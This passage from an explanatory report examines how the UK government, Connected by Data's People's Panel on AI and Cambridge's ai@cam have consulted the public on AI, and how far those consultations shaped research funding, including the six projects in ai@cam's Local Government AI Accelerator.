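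### No fifth wave, but a new survey

No fifth wave appears to be public as of December 2026, although DSIT described the tracker as annual and the fourth report discussed plans for future waves. In July 2026 the department instead published the first results of a different study, the DSIT Public Engagement Survey.

This survey is much larger and better sampled. DSIT (2026) drew 83,694 addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list and invited up to four people aged 16 or over at each to take part. After quality checks, it had answers from 30,698 people, collected between November 2025 and March 2026. People could reply online or on paper, and DSIT sent paper forms to some addresses in the most deprived areas and to some where it expected all the residents to be 65 or over. The main sample could therefore include people who are seldom online, without a separate telephone survey. Only about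 a quarter of the households replied, which is the survey's main weakness.

Both surveys cover whether people have heard of AI, whether they use it, and what benefits and risks they see in it. In the new survey, 97% were aware of AI, 47% thought it could make information or advice easier to get, and 74% were concerned that it might produce inaccurate information.

The new survey cannot continue the tracker's trends. In 2024, 60% of the tracker's online respondents had used a chatbot in the previous three months. In the new survey, 59% had used some form of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) over the same length of time. The tracker recruits online and may have overstated how many people used chatbots in 2024. That is a likelier explanation for the similar figures than use of AI standing still for well over a year.

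DSIT doesn't present the new survey as the tracker's successor either. The new survey's questions on digital skills and internet access cover topics that used to be in the culture department's Participation Survey, and DSIT warns against directly comparing even those results. DSIT calls the new survey continuous, so it should eventually produce trends. For now it only partly overlaps with the tracker, whose opinion data ends in summer 2024.

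None of the new survey's headline findings is about which AI research to fund. DSIT reports that 73% think scientists should take an active role in informing debates about public policy, but that question concerns scientists' influence on policy rather than the public's influence on science.

### The commissioned workshops

Since 2022 the government has also commissioned at least four exercises in which people discussed AI at greater length than a survey allows.

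The research company BritainThinks ran the first for CDEI in 2022, on how the government should govern AI. It was meant to inform the AI white paper of March 2023, which set out how existing regulators should supervise AI in their own sectors. Participants' views could therefore have changed the rules that companies follow. But the government did not use the white paper to decide which research to fund, so even a direct citation in it would be evidence of influence on regulation only.

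In 2023, six focus groups discussed foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Of the four subjects, this was the closest to research because companies were still rapidly developing the models. But millions of people were already using chatbots built on them, so the discussions came too late to count as upstream engagement.

The Home Office and Sciencewise held a dialogue on AI in policing with 58 people in 2025. A dialogue on policing has a clear use in policy, because the Home Office and police forces can decide which tools officers use and under what conditions. A dialogue for a research funder would have needed a different question, such as whether to spend money on making facial recognition more accurate or on finding out how officers respond when it is wrong.

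The fourth exercise was a dialogue on AI skills that Ipsos ran for DSIT, published in January 2026. Its subject was how people can adapt to AI, with the technology largely taken as given. That subject touches on the fear of losing work to AI, which topped the tracker's list of risks in 2023. But the obvious response to a dialogue on skills is better training, which DSIT could provide without changing any AI research.

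All four exercises fall short on the first of the three questions, because none was about the direction of AI research. Participants may still have mentioned research, just as people in the 2016 workshops brought up jobs. But passing remarks are difficult for a funder to use, and much less useful than a ranking of funding options like the one from the nanomedicine dialogue.

### Why the government asks about use

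Nesta, a British innovation charity, offers an explanation for this focus on use. A handful of companies build the foundation models on which most AI tools depend, so the public has little influence over the early stages of development. By the time a school or police force considers a tool, a company has already made the most important decisions about the underlying model, and the public can influence only how organisations use the tool.

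This account fits the most powerful models well, since a British department can't redirect an American company's research. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon raised a similar problem with private companies in 2014.

Nesta's argument doesn't explain why the government has not asked the public about the research it funds through UKRI. DSIT has been responsible for the tracker since 2023 and could have asked respondents how to divide public money between, say, medical AI, checking systems for bias and studying the effects on employment. EPSRC consulted people about its own spending in 2008, even though companies were developing medical products then too.

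The commissioners' responsibilities probably explain more. CDEI's job was to encourage trustworthy innovation with data and AI, the Home Office is responsible for policing, and the team working on skills needed advice about skills. Each asked about decisions within its own remit. Sciencewise's policy-hook rule reinforces this, because a department with no research budget to allocate has no research decision to offer.

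On this explanation, UKRI is best placed to ask the public about research. It already has a regular way of reaching them, because Ipsos carried out the 2025 *Public Attitudes to Science* survey on its behalf. A survey question could show which broad areas of AI research people favour, and a dialogue could then explore why. The results would apply only to publicly funded research, but UKRI could act on them itself.

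## Two groups of citizens close to a decision: the People's Panel on AI and the Cambridge dialogues

Two organisations outside government have held dialogues on AI close to a decision. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, ran the People's Panel on AI in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, held dialogues in 2024 and 2025–26, and used the second when choosing research projects to fund.

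### Why Connected by Data set up the panel

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. About 150 people attended, including ministers and leaders from industry, academia and civil society, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that such discussions must also involve the people AI affects.

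In *Let's give people power over AI*, Jeni Tennison and Tim Davies, the founder and research director of Connected by Data, argue more broadly that the people who live with a technology should have the authority to make ethical decisions about it. They warn that if everyone believes only AI's creators understand its effects, those creators get to decide how others use and regulate it.

The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery also contributed, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation, according to Connected by Data (2024). The Sortition Foundation chose members by lottery, balancing age, gender, ethnicity, familiarity with AI, region, rural or urban location and local deprivation. The facilitators had planned for 12 members, according to Hopkins Van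 Mil's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), and 11 took part.

Connected by Data and Hopkins Van Mil, a social research agency, designed and ran the panel in six weeks. Henrietta Hopkins, the agency's director, had worried that this was too fast for proper deliberation, but said afterwards that her team had not dropped any of its principles.

### The week in London

Members spent four days at the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit. They attended sessions at the British Library, tried out generative AI tools and talked to scientists at an event run by the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. On 2 November, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), they watched recordings of the final session of the summit's first day and questioned four experts, including a DSIT official. They agreed their recommendations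 the next morning and presented them that afternoon.

Tennison and Davies say that most members associated AI with fear at the start, and became more hopeful as they learned what current systems could not do. For example, they found that ChatGPT could not tell them that day's weather. This is the organisers' impression of 11 people, but it suggests that a survey and a four-day panel could get quite different answers from the same person.

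### What the panel recommended

The panel made seven recommendations, which Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out in full:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south involved
2. a UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home, at work and in communities
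4. training to help people into work alongside AI, perhaps paid for by a levy on employers
5. a continuing national conversation on AI, with the People's Panel kept in place
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency at all times from everyone involved, for instance through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models

Members also reviewed what they had heard during the week. They were glad that the summit had taken safety seriously and drawn comparisons with nuclear power and airlines. They wanted to hear more about AI and the climate, the power of technologists, the harm AI already does through social media, and how citizens should be involved. They also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

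None of the seven recommendations is about which research to fund. The most technical idea is the flight recorder, which the AI Fringe report describes as a tamper-proof record of a system's private activity that investigators could open when something went wrong. Engineers would have to work out what to record and how to protect trade secrets, so a funder could turn this into a research call. But the panel offered it as an example of transparency and did not ask anyone to fund work on it.

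Members came closer to setting research priorities in an exercise where they imagined a 2028 in which AI had gone well. They pictured progress in cancer research, better crop rotation, and more independence for people with limited mobility. Nobody asked them to choose between these goals or to say whether the goals should get public money ahead of other things. Their task was to assess the week's events, suggest how the public might take part in decisions about AI, and make recommendations to government, industry, universities and civil society.

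### Too late for the summit

A week before the summit, Camrose (2023) described how the government had consulted people on AI in a written answer in Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*. Camrose said that DSIT had held four official events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, and had taken questions from the public on the social network X. Camrose added that CDEI had recently run focus groups and deliberative dialogues on AI. Camrose did not say what role citizens' assemblies might play, although the question was about this.

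Most of this engagement in preparation for the summit was therefore with organisations. CDEI's work reached ordinary people, but Camrose described it as part of a continuing programme and did not link it to any item on the summit's agenda.

The People's Panel could not have influenced the summit's statements on research, because it reported on 3 November, the day after the summit closed. By then the participating countries had committed to state-led testing and safety research. They had also backed a report on the science of frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UK had set out plans for an AI Safety Institute.

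Marietje Schaake of Stanford University separately raised one of its themes at the Bletchley Park summit, where she described calls to put randomly selected citizens on AI advisory bodies. That would give citizens a place in governance, though not necessarily a say over research budgets.

Connected by Data has since said that this kind of panel may make members of the public influential voices without making them decision-makers. Two members of the People's Panel opened a techUK conference on digital ethics that December, and the panel had its own chapter in the AI Fringe's report, but neither led to a documented change in what anyone researched.

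### What became of the panel

Two weeks after the summit, most members had agreed to stay involved, according to Davies's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023). They met on Zoom every month. Connected by Data had not planned for this and promised support only until the end of March 2024. It used its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) to appeal for sponsors to keep the panel going. It is unclear whether the full panel met after March, and the government does not seem to have taken it on.

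Some members of the 2023 People's Panel probably continued in a smaller group. Public Voices in AI, a research project that RAi UK and EPSRC funded, hired Connected by Data to run a six-person advisory panel from mid-2024 to March 2025. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* lists its members as Margaret, Sharif, Samer, Farheen, Cameron and Adam, and three of those first names match members of the 2023 panel.

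This group had more contact with research than the original panel. Its members discussed which uses of AI a survey should cover and which communities the proposed studies had missed. They also gave DSIT officials their views on early designs for the government's new digital centre. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* reports that the researchers took the group's advice to present an evidence review as a webtoon, an online comic. So members of the public affected how a publicly funded project communicated its work, but the project studied public opinion on AI and did not develop AI systems.

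Connected by Data also wanted every future summit to include a panel like this one. It is unclear whether the summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi gave citizens any formal role. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes a citizens' track at the 2027 summit in Geneva, on the grounds that international meetings have given little space to the hopes and fears of the people affected.

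### Cambridge's first dialogue

Hopkins Van Mil also ran both Cambridge dialogues. ai@cam's chair, Neil Lawrence, had served on the Royal Society's machine learning working group.

In September 2024, 21 people in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge each spent a day discussing AI in public services and received £180. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports on the sessions. Participants talked in small groups with AI specialists about four of the new Labour government's priorities: health, education, crime and policing, and energy and net zero.

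Participants wanted AI to act as a "co-pilot" that takes over paperwork and leaves decisions to people. They expected services to say when they were using AI and to keep alternatives for people who don't use digital tools. On research, they hoped AI could speed up the development of new drugs.

Many participants mentioned job losses at the start of the day, but the subject then faded. Harris and colleagues attribute this to the dialogue's focus on overworked public services, where AI looked more like help than competition. In 2016, by contrast, participants had kept returning to jobs unprompted. How prominent a concern becomes can therefore depend heavily on the examples organisers choose.

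ai@cam planned to use the results in its Policy Lab, which brings research evidence to policymakers. In ai@cam's *Using AI for public benefit* (2024), its director, Jessica Montgomery, also wrote that the university could connect such conversations to "upstream technology development". But no funding decision depended on this first dialogue.

### From a dialogue to a funding call

The second dialogue did have a link to a funding decision. According to ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government*, one aim was to inform the selection criteria for future research projects on that subject. In November 2025, 95 people from Cambridgeshire spent five days on an online platform, considering five fictionalised examples and keeping a diary of their dealings with council services. On 14 November, 29 of them met for a workshop in Cambridge.

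Participants were cautiously optimistic. They wanted councils to start from real needs, use AI for routine work, and have people make any decision that directly affected someone's life. They also asked for openness about how systems work, easy access to a person, protection for jobs, attention to climate impacts, and public involvement at every stage. They disagreed about using AI to predict things about people, such as who might become homeless.

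ai@cam opened its funding call on 8 December. As ai@cam's *Local Government AI Accelerator* explains, reviewers would judge each proposal on its public benefit, technical feasibility, partnership with a council, potential to spread to other councils, and value as a source of lessons. Under public benefit, they would ask whether the approach matched public expectations from the dialogues, "particularly regarding human oversight, transparency, and accessibility". Applicants also had to explain how their project addressed the concerns that participants had raised.

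This is direct written evidence that a public dialogue on AI fed into a research funder's selection criteria. The second dialogue's effect is less clear. Participants in 2024 had already asked for human oversight, transparency and alternatives to digital services, so ai@cam might have written much the same criterion without consulting anyone in 2025.

The criteria also omitted some of what participants wanted. The call does not mention job losses, energy use or the reinvestment of savings, although an applicant could have covered them under ethics. Teams had to work with council staff throughout the project but could leave out residents. ai@cam later brought residents in itself.

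Residents in effect helped set the standards for a good project, but councils had more influence over the subjects of the research. ai@cam's *What Local Government Needs from AI* (2025) describes how council staff presented 21 projects to Cambridge researchers on 24 November. The call allowed any topic but directed applicants to the needs that councils had raised.

### The six projects and what participants made of them

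ai@cam's *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (April 2026) named the six winning projects. Each could receive up to £25,000 from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. The total would be at most £150,000, a hundredth of the £15 million at stake in the 2008 nanomedicine dialogue.

On 15 May, 26 participants returned to question the researchers. Three of them had taken part only online in the first phase, and Hopkins Van Mil added them to bring in more people from lower socio-economic groups, especially those with experience of social housing. The table draws on ai@cam's *AI in Local Government* (2026), the final report on the dialogue.

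| Project | What it would do | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Match maps in planning applications to official maps | A suitable job for AI, but it might remove entry-level posts |
| SHIFT | Help planners survey housebuilders and analyse the replies | Low-risk and useful to every council, though summaries could miss unusual answers |
| PRISM | Predict which social housing will need repairs | It could make homes healthier, but councils already fail to fix faults they know about |
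| Fly-tipping detection | Spot dumped rubbish using cameras on bin lorries | A popular use of existing cameras, but removing rubbish is harder than reporting it |
| Choice-based lettings | Analyse how people in Camden bid for social housing | It could make people's chances clearer, but it wouldn't create any more homes |
| Human-Oriented AI | Design an ethical framework for a system that identifies vulnerable tenants | Staff should build a relationship with tenants before acting on a label |

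Participants thought MAPLE and SHIFT were good places to start, and accepted that early projects should be low-risk. But they wanted later research to deal more with everyday services that residents use. One person said contacting the council through its website was "still a nightmare". Their preference suggests that the selection criteria had not produced quite the set of projects they would have chosen.

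The fly-tipping project shows how this could happen. In November, participants had been enthusiastic about using cameras on bin lorries to find potholes. Researchers then received money to use the same kind of camera to find dumped rubbish, which many participants did not consider a major problem. Some hoped that potholes would come next.

The mismatch over consent was more serious. In the first phase, participants had said that AI tools shouldn't use data from residents who hadn't agreed to it. Yet the lettings project uses nearly a decade of Camden's records, and PRISM uses data on tenants' vulnerability. Both teams work with data that doesn't identify individuals, which protects people's privacy but doesn't mean they consented. Participants raised the issue of consent again when they heard about PRISM.

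### How far to trust Cambridge's account

Because ai@cam had chosen the projects by May, the second phase could affect only how researchers carried them out. ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) says that the discussions "informed the projects as they developed". The final report's chapter on the projects lists many suggestions from participants, such as asking residents to check the maps that MAPLE processes, but doesn't identify any changes the teams made. The projects run for up to a year, so changes may still come.

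ai@cam is also assessing its own work. It commissioned the dialogue, wrote the criteria and published the results, and Lawrence and Montgomery recorded the videos that introduced participants to AI and to the purpose of the dialogue. Jennifer Schooling of Anglia Ruskin University, the outside specialist at the November workshop, later became a collaborator on one of the winning projects. The praise for the university in the final report therefore deserves some caution, although the report also includes plenty of criticism of the projects.

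Stronger evidence would come from the proposals that ai@cam rejected. For instance, if reviewers turned down a technically good project because it lacked human oversight, the dialogue would have changed what researchers did. ai@cam has published the criteria and the winners, but apparently not the reviewers' scores or the unsuccessful bids.

### Wide questions and narrow ones

Connected by Data had no research money to allocate, so it could let its panel discuss almost anything, from global government to social media. One member asked whether the debate should start from what is good for society rather than from technology. No organisation had agreed in advance to answer such questions. ai@cam asked about a much narrower subject, but it controlled the application form and could write participants' views into it within weeks.

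Despite the narrower remit, the Cambridge participants asked whether AI was the right thing to spend money on. Some suggested that the council could reduce fly-tipping by charging less to collect bulky waste, and one thought it could have hired another person to clear the backlog of maps. ai@cam recorded both ideas, but its scheme could not fund either because every project had to involve AI.
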